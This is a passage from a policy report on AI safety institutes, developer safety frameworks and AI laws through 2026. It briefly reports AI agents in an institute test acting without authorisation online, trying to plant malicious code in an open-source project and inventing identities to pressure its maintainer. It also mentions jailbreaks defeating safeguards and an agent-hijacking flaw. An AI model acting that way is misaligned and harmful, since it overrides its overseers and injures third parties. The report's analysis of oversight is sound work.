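| Kenya | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Took part in joint tests |
| China | None of its own (2025) | None of its own (2025) | None | None known | Only by member bodies |
| Germany | From two existing agencies | Not settled | None planned | Not settled | Too early |

Britain and the United States clearly have working institutes. Britain's has also written testing software, called Inspect, that several other national institutes now use. In July 2026, the British institute had a serious accident when AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. Wählisch notes that the institute had given the agents internet access and was not actively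 monitoring them. The institute discovered the problem itself and published an account. The accident reflects badly on its precautions, but also shows that it was doing real testing. Similarly, new human rights commissions could make a country's record look worse by doing their job.

Singapore's case is less clear. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the Digital Trust Centre had become a safety institute or just taken the title. It has since led joint tests with other network members, including one of how safely models respond in ten languages, and published advice on testing complete AI systems. Kenya also contributed to the joint tests, one of which covered Swahili. But the network's founding statement allows "government mandated offices" as members alongside institutes, so a country can be a full member without having a laboratory. Counting every member as an institute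 would therefore treat Kenya's membership as equivalent to Britain's.

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris. On the registration page, the organisers called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. It is a coalition of universities, laboratories and government research centres, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later that year it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Without a Chinese website, the association was presumably not meant mainly for a Chinese audience.

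Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. By that standard it is doing its job, and it falls short only if it is expected to do the same work as the British and American institutes. Some of its members do test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published evaluations of dangerous capabilities that used Britain's Inspect software. The laboratory would probably have done this anyway, so the association may have almost no effect on testing. It may matter more by helping experts who worry about catastrophic risks get more attention from the Chinese government.

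The Chinese government may be building its testing capacity elsewhere. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began work on a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026. Chinese companies could do much more testing, or at least be more open about it. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine models had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately.

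Germany's institute started as what the government calls a virtual institution, with staff borrowed from the federal cybersecurity agency and the federal network regulator. A ministry spokesperson said in August 2026 that these staff were already at work. The government has not settled the institute's budget, legal form or location, and four cities are competing to host it. These gaps are poor evidence of decoupling, because the institute is only a few months old and Britain's began as a temporary taskforce. If the German institute still has only borrowed staff in 2028, it will look much more like Rwanda's unopened AI office.

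### One model, from agreement to report

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That autumn Anthropic gave the American and British institutes early access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes jointly tested whether it could help with dangerous biology, carry out cyberattacks, and do software and AI development, and whether users could get around its safeguards.

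The institutes tested the model partly by grading its answers to questions and partly by giving it tools and letting it work alone. In one kind of cyber exercise, a tester hides a string of text in a deliberately flawed computer system, and the model has to find the flaw and retrieve the text. The American institute used 40 public exercises of this kind. The model solved 13 (32.5 percent) and the best of the older comparison models solved 14 (35 percent), a difference too small to mean much. On tasks that involved improving another AI model, the new model did better, scoring 57 percent against 48 percent.

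The results on safeguards were worse for Anthropic. Both institutes tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and these routinely got past the model's built-in safeguards. That was normal for AI models at the time, and the institutes called their findings preliminary.

The institutes tested the model before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and published their report four weeks after the release. There was no policy-practice decoupling in this case, because the government institutes got access, did competent work under time pressure and published the results, including unflattering ones. However, the report did not describe any change that Anthropic had made because of the findings, so readers could not tell whether the testing had made anyone safer.

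### What developers changed

Companies have since given more specific accounts. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of manipulating the agent could have taken control of the computer systems it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that a test led to a repair, but the institute found the flaws after the product's release. It had used its early access to learn how the system worked.

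OpenAI also said that Britain's institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that the company had changed its software and filters in response. Anthropic said the same month that one of the attacks government testers had found had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests. That figure comes from the annual report of the ministry that runs the institute.

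All of these sources have some reason to give a favourable account, which makes the companies look responsible and helps the ministry justify its spending. Still, details such as a fix within one day are unlikely to be invented, and the institutes could contradict them. It seems safe to conclude that testing has led developers to fix real faults. None of these accounts mentions a company that delayed or cancelled a release because of an institute's test, though this may have happened privately.

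The safeguards themselves have improved. In its December 2025 trends report, the British institute said it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any harmful request, in every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute's earlier findings may have contributed to this, and so may the companies' own security teams, which had plenty of reasons to work on the same problem.

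The companies and institutes could separate these contributions by searching the same model independently before comparing notes. Suppose a company finds 20 flaws, an institute finds 12, and 4 are on both lists. The institute has then added 8 flaws that the company missed. The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist in total. The company found 4 of the institute's 12 flaws, or a third, so its 20 flaws are probably about a third of the total, which would be 60. Together the two teams found 28, which leaves about 32 undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because flaws that are easy for everyone to find inflate the overlap.

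The public currently rarely gets such figures. Wählisch points out that a company can mention government testing when it releases a model without disclosing what the testers found, what it did in response or whether the institute thought this was enough. An institute that criticises a company too strongly may also lose access to the company's next model. Both problems could turn testing into a formality that reassures customers whether or not it changed the product.

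### Seventeen days without access

Britain's institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but in November 2026 the institute still relied on their goodwill. Voluntary cooperation worked well for a while. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

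The US government put this arrangement at risk. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official gave the reason that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

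The American government dropped the request on 11 October, 17 days after that report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. By then the public had been using the new models for almost three weeks. The institute could have used the public versions, but it would have missed the chance to report a flaw before release. It also often needs access that ordinary customers don't get, such as to a version of a model with weaker safeguards.

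This fits Downs and colleagues' account. Sharing a model with Britain had few drawbacks for the companies and brought them useful advice and a good reputation. Once it meant offending their own government, sharing became less attractive. The institute's staff, budget and skills were the same in late September as in August, so the usual checks for policy-practice decoupling would not have detected a problem.

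A British law on testing would have limited effect. Parliament could forbid companies to sell an untested model in Britain, but it could not stop the American government from ordering American companies to withhold one from testing. The companies would then have to choose between obeying that order and selling in Britain, and many would probably launch late in Britain or not at all. Two days after the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed an agreement on AI security, under which they will exchange information and consider coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They can pool their expertise, but neither can offer the other much access to American models.

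### From safety to security

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI.

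Most of this was not new. The institute had tested models for cyber and biological risks from the start, and the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, done before the institute was renamed, covered both. It also kept working on other areas of AI safety. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The British institute's name therefore changed more than its work, though researchers who study discrimination by AI systems lost a possible ally.

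The change in the United States went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to give more weight to national security and American competitiveness, including by assessing foreign AI systems and resisting what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation. That September the center published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American ones. It also kept testing American models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and after the renaming it found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its technical work therefore continued, but the government used some of it for a different purpose.

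The experience of anticorruption agencies suggests that a new mission could weaken an institute even if its staff keep working. Indonesia's parliament weakened a successful anticorruption commission by changing the law that governed it. A government can redirect an AI institute much more easily, because few are protected by law. The US government gave its institute a new name and mission in a single announcement. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, which resemble the legal safeguards that Linos and Pegram found useful for human rights commissions.

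The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Its members had planned from the beginning to develop common testing practices, so their 2026 guidance continues that work. But their 2024 mission statement also included studying risks and suggesting ways to reduce them, while the new name covers only measurement. This narrower task may have helped keep the United States, whose government disliked international oversight of AI, in the network. Singapore and Canada have kept "safety" in their institutes' names, and Germany uses both "safety" and "security".

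### The American actions of June 2026

The American institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but the American government did so by other means in June 2026. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that in May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed AI companies on a planned executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release. The order, which President Trump signed in June, called for a voluntary process in which developers would share new models with the government up to 30 days before release, and said this would not become a licensing regime.

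On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that people would use the models in cyberattacks, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. Anthropic presumably had to withdraw the models altogether because it could not easily ensure that no foreigner was using them. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

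Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that company executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet.

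The White House still described all this as voluntary. An official told Quartz (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, the government had also taken over deciding which organisations could use the companies' restricted cybersecurity models. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

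This is the reverse of policy-practice decoupling, because the government did more than its written policy allowed for. The United States could stop a dangerous release, even though its institute's formal mandate suggested otherwise, because the developers were in its jurisdiction and it already had strong export laws. The number of countries with a safety institute is therefore a poor guide to which governments can restrain a developer.

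Such decisions are hard to evaluate from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House met companies in August to discuss a draft of the review process but had no plans to publish it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review would cover only closed models, which stay on the developer's own servers. Models that anyone can download would not be reviewed, even though their developers cannot take them back after release.

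It is also unclear how much the institute contributed. It is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order to Anthropic, and the institute's testers may have warned officials about the models. If they did, the institute had a large effect without using any power of its own. If the warning came from intelligence agencies or Anthropic itself, the government would probably have done the same without an institute.

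### The call for mandatory testing

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for tighter control of the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests and breaking into real computer systems.

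The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. This would address Britain's main weakness. But they listed it among the things companies should include in their own safety protocols, and did not promise laws making it compulsory. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance, but a government could sign all of this without changing anything at home.

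Of the network's ten members, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, while Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. China, which is not a member, did not sign either. The United States and Britain have the best-known institutes, and most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. Of the signatories, the European Commission has the most power over those developers, because the EU's AI Act already requires companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe to evaluate them, and lets the Commission demand access.

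The call has had some diplomatic success. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November several governments and leading AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities. Two weeks later the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, and Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the call. But almost any government could agree to the summit's main message without testing any models. As Ranne's ministry summarised it, AI development should be human-centric and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

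## The safety promises AI developers made to governments

Governments had been getting promises from AI companies for almost a year before the Seoul summit of May 2024. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. In November 2023, at Bletchley, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute this access by late April 2024. The Seoul promises were more specific, and outsiders could check one of them because it had a deadline.

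### What sixteen companies signed

The first companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records later signatories, which brought the total to 20.

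Each of the sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text. The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They promised to give the work enough staff and money, and to tell the public how they were carrying it out.

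For example, a company might set its threshold at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. It would test each new model for this ability. If a model had it, the company would add filters and guard the model against theft. If those precautions were not good enough, the company would not release the model.

However, the companies choose their own thresholds, can withhold commercially sensitive information, and can change their approach if they publicly explain why. A company could therefore keep its promise by publishing an undemanding framework and following it, the kind of compliance Downs and colleagues warned about.

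### Who published a framework

By March 2025, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker kept by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had a framework, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

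Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so at most seven of the ten published because of the promise. Naver published in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It is hard to think of a reason other than the promise for six companies in three countries to publish in the same ten days. Six signatories did not keep the promise, and probably about six others published because of it.

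Almost none of the companies that missed the deadline seem to have published a framework later. xAI released a draft in February, said it would finish it within three months, and finished it in August. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve published frameworks, the same number as in March. Mistral and Z.ai still had none when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Cole and Ramirez found that human rights commissions did better after several years, but these companies had no new office whose staff might gradually come to take the job seriously.

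The frameworks also varied in quality. A watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), graded them nine days after the deadline and found that ten of the sixteen companies had missed at least part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group criticized even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague thresholds. This is a serious fault because a company can always decide that its latest model has not reached a vague threshold.

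### Publishing a framework and following it

Most of the evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. Anthropic's entry relies on its own answer to a survey, and xAI did not return the survey.

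Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the older White House promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

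The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13 percent. The highest marks were for labelling AI-generated sound and images, at 92 percent, but half the companies got these points without doing anything because they made no such models. The lowest were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent in one place, but the individual scores it reports add up to 17.)

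A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. A company with excellent security that it chose not to discuss would score zero on security, and the companies had promised public reports on only one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that companies should show publicly how they keep their public promises. That is reasonable, but the 53 percent still measures disclosure, and the share of promises kept could be much higher or lower.

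The study also can't show what the promises changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would do anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than a year to prepare, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business. Tolbert and Zucker similarly found that American cities that adopted civil service rules early had their own reasons for wanting them.

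The *AI Safety Index* covers more than promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with scores from 0 to 4.3. The table compares these scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and lists what each company had signed or filed by June 2026.

| Company | Score 2025 | Score 2026 | Seoul framework | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice |
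|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Published | Filed | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Published | Filed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Published | Filed | Signed |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Published | None | Declined |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | Promised, not published | None | No position |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | Did not sign | None | No position |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | Published | None | Safety chapter only |
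| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | Did not sign | None | No position |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | Promised, not published | None | Signed |

The institute changed some indicators between the two editions, so small differences in scores mean little, but xAI's score fell by almost half. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but came last, behind two Chinese companies that had signed neither. This suggests that a company's signatures are a poor guide to its conduct, particularly since the index gives some credit for signing.

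Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the experts are not neutral. Several are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute has long called for strong action against catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because the businesses that use such models add their own safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low score, but a company can publish both its models and a safety framework, as Meta had.

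The Hiroshima reports in the table come from a voluntary scheme that the G7 started and the OECD runs. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, such as risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Only three of the nine companies had filed one. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are headquartered in G7 countries. Companies describe their own practices, so the reports are useful mainly for holding them to those descriptions later.

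### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, in what it called an experimental release. It did not publish a model card at that time. A model card is the document in which a developer describes what a model can do and how it tested the model's safety. Google published a short card on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments.

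The parliamentarians consider a model deployed once anyone can use it, whatever the company calls it. The signatories at Seoul had promised to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they did so. People had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests, and even the fuller model card mentioned outside testers without naming them. The letter asked Google to count public access as deployment, publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and say which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

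Google had said in April that it used experimental releases to get feedback, that it had already tested the model, and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. General availability came in June, so by Google's definition the card was about two months early. In response to the letter, Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's institute, had checked the model. It did not make clear whether they had done so before 25 March.

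Google has the better case on the wording, because the Seoul text does not define deployment, mention model cards or set a date for publishing anything about a particular model. But information about a model's risks is most useful before people start using it, so the parliamentarians have the better case on the purpose. Nobody had the job of deciding between them, and the governments that announced the Seoul commitments did not set up anything like the Financial Action Task Force's evaluations.

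Google later changed its practice. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, again as a preview, it published a model card the same day. The letter may have contributed, but by then European law already imposed duties on developers and California had passed its own law.

### Rewriting the frameworks

Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Some revision is sensible, because the first versions dealt with models that did not exist yet.

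Many changes made the frameworks stricter or more complete. Google expanded its framework to cover risks from manipulation and from models that resist their operators' control. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks, and promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave. Sometimes a company weakened its written framework around the time it strengthened its safeguards in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand. About a week later it applied its stricter set of protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

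Several developers have weakened their promises to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt the training of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough, and promised regular risk reports with outside review. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

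The companies mainly argue that a pause by one developer achieves little if the others carry on, and might leave the most advanced models to the least careful developer. This resembles the trade model of Downs and colleagues, in which neither state will keep its tariffs low unless the other does too. The objection is that if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for all. A pledge to pause also matters most when competition is intense, which is when these exceptions apply.

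The exceptions for competition are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which contains no such exception. The signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But a company can still comply by raising its threshold.

These revisions also make decoupling harder to measure. A researcher who compares a company's conduct with its current framework may find full compliance because the company has removed the part it was unlikely to follow. The first published version is a better baseline, as long as the researcher allows for changes that corrected real mistakes.

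### A risk report and its private version

One of Anthropic's new risk reports, from August 2026, received an unusually close outside check, which covered, among other things, how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's policy sets an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of this kind. If each model helps build the next one much faster, there is less time to find out whether the new model is safe.

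In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

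Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

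The public sentence was literally true if the central estimate was right, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers also needed to know how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about it, and the sentence left out both.

Anthropic followed its procedure. It wrote the report, let an outsider read the private version, and let the outsider publish a conclusion that Anthropic may not have liked. But it also decided what evidence the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. An October review of another part of the report was on stricter terms. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, but according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's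 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company could have vetoed the whole review, a power that governments reviewed by the Financial Action Task Force do not have over their grades.

### Staff who raise objections

Two interview studies of AI ethics staff, who worked on problems such as bias and privacy, help explain how a company can sincerely hold a principle and still not act on it. Both studies predate most of these frameworks.

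*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) found that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled in the technology companies whose ethics staff it studied. The companies rewarded product launches, which ethical objections could delay. Managers judged teams by numbers, and prevented harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. Anyone who raised a problem therefore took a personal risk, especially people from marginalised groups.

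For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 people in similar jobs. These staff had little formal power over products, so they looked for chances to influence them. Product teams listened more when ethics staff presented a problem as one of product quality or coming regulation. This approach had some success, but problems that were neither a legal risk nor a product fault tended to be left out.

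Meyer and Rowan thought organisations protect their daily work by not inspecting it closely. Here the companies hired people to inspect the work but gave them no authority to stop it. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, reached a similar conclusion about a risk framework from the American standards agency NIST. However, they used AI models to play the employees, so their result is only suggestive.

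Some of these teams did not last. Microsoft disbanded one of its ethics teams in early 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year. OpenAI dissolved its team on the long-term control of AI in May 2024, in the week before it signed the Seoul commitments. It had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he left that the team had struggled to get enough.

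The frameworks have since given safety staff a clearer role, because a company that follows its framework has to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. It is less certain that the staff can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement.

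### When promises became law

The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulations covered the same issues. Laws in the EU and California now do. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, or in another way if they decline to sign it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

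| | Seoul promise | EU AI Act and code | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Give to regulator | Publish and follow |
| Report on a new model | General openness | Give to regulator | Publish by release |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report | Report, usually within 15 days |
| Largest fine | None | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation |
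| Fines possible from | Never | August 2026 | January 2026 |

For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $3 billion, while California's $1 million would be negligible. California's law may still affect what companies do, because a company that breaks its own published framework now breaks the law, and because employees who report serious dangers are protected. Those protections reduce the personal risk that Ali and her co-authors described, at least for people who work on catastrophic risks.

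The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, even though Meta had declined to sign the European code. But the experts still found that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The models were also becoming more dangerous during this time, which gave companies another reason to write more.

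Mistral has published no framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has written one, because the European code lets a company give its framework to the regulator without publishing the whole document. If Mistral has done this, the law got the company to write a framework when its public promise had not.

Under the California law, the state's attorney general can now take disputes over safety frameworks to court. In February 2026 the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for cyberattacks, and its framework seemed to require extra safeguards for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the dispute was over a few words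 that the company could have written more clearly.

California's law holds companies to their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. The law does not set the thresholds, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt. It cited competition and the lack of government action, and OpenAI had loosened its framework before California passed the law, so the law is probably not the main cause. Still, company lawyers now have good reason to treat every sentence of a framework as a commitment the company might violate.

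In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) argues that new regulation can leave an organisation with less control over its AI systems, because the organisation adds committees and reports until nobody clearly has the authority to intervene. Frimpong offers no data, and the argument fits a bank that buys its AI from a supplier better than it fits the supplier. But it describes how developers could comply with both laws without making anything safer, which would be means-ends decoupling.

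American federal policy is moving in the same direction as Europe's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them would require the regulator's approval before any advanced model is released. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Like the consultants who write India's impact assessments, these auditors would work for the company they examine, which gives them a reason to find few problems.

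## When practice follows adoption, and what that predicts for AI

In nearly all of the eight cases, some governments or companies put into practice what they had adopted and others did not. The table compares the cases on six conditions that might explain the difference. "Cost of failure" means what a government or company loses if it adopts something and then does nothing. The last column shows whether the work got done, which is a lower standard than whether it achieved its purpose. The entries are rough judgements, because most rows group together very different countries.

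| Case | Organised demand at home | Legal powers | Technical capacity | Outside measurement of practice | Cost of failure | Time since adoption | Did practice follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science councils | Little | Mostly advisory | Low in Africa, higher in Latin America | Hardly any | None | About 20 years by 1979 | Rarely in Africa, more in Latin America |
| Human rights treaties and commissions | Strong in some countries | Weak for treaties, varied for commissions | Varied | Yearly reports, peer grades | Reputation | Decades | Partly for commissions, disputed for treaties |
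| Environmental laws and ministries | Often strong | Considerable on paper | Uneven | Good on emissions, poor on enforcement | Lawsuits and delayed projects | Decades | Partly |
| Anticorruption agencies | Strong in Hong Kong and Indonesia | From advice to prosecution | Often low | Expert ratings | Low | Up to 50 years | In a few countries |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Little, apart from banks | Strong | High in rich states | Official grades, undercover emails | Blacklisting, mainly of small states | Up to 35 years | Mostly in law, partly in conduct |
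| AI strategies and committees | Little | Few | Often low | A few researchers | None | Up to 9 years | For about half of policies, generously measured |
| AI safety institutes | Growing | None over releases | High in Britain and the US | Little | Low | Up to 3 years | In Britain and the US, unclear in several others |
| AI companies' promises | Staff and campaigners | None until recent laws | High | Watchdogs, outside evaluators | Reputation, now also fines | About 3 years | Easy parts more than costly ones |

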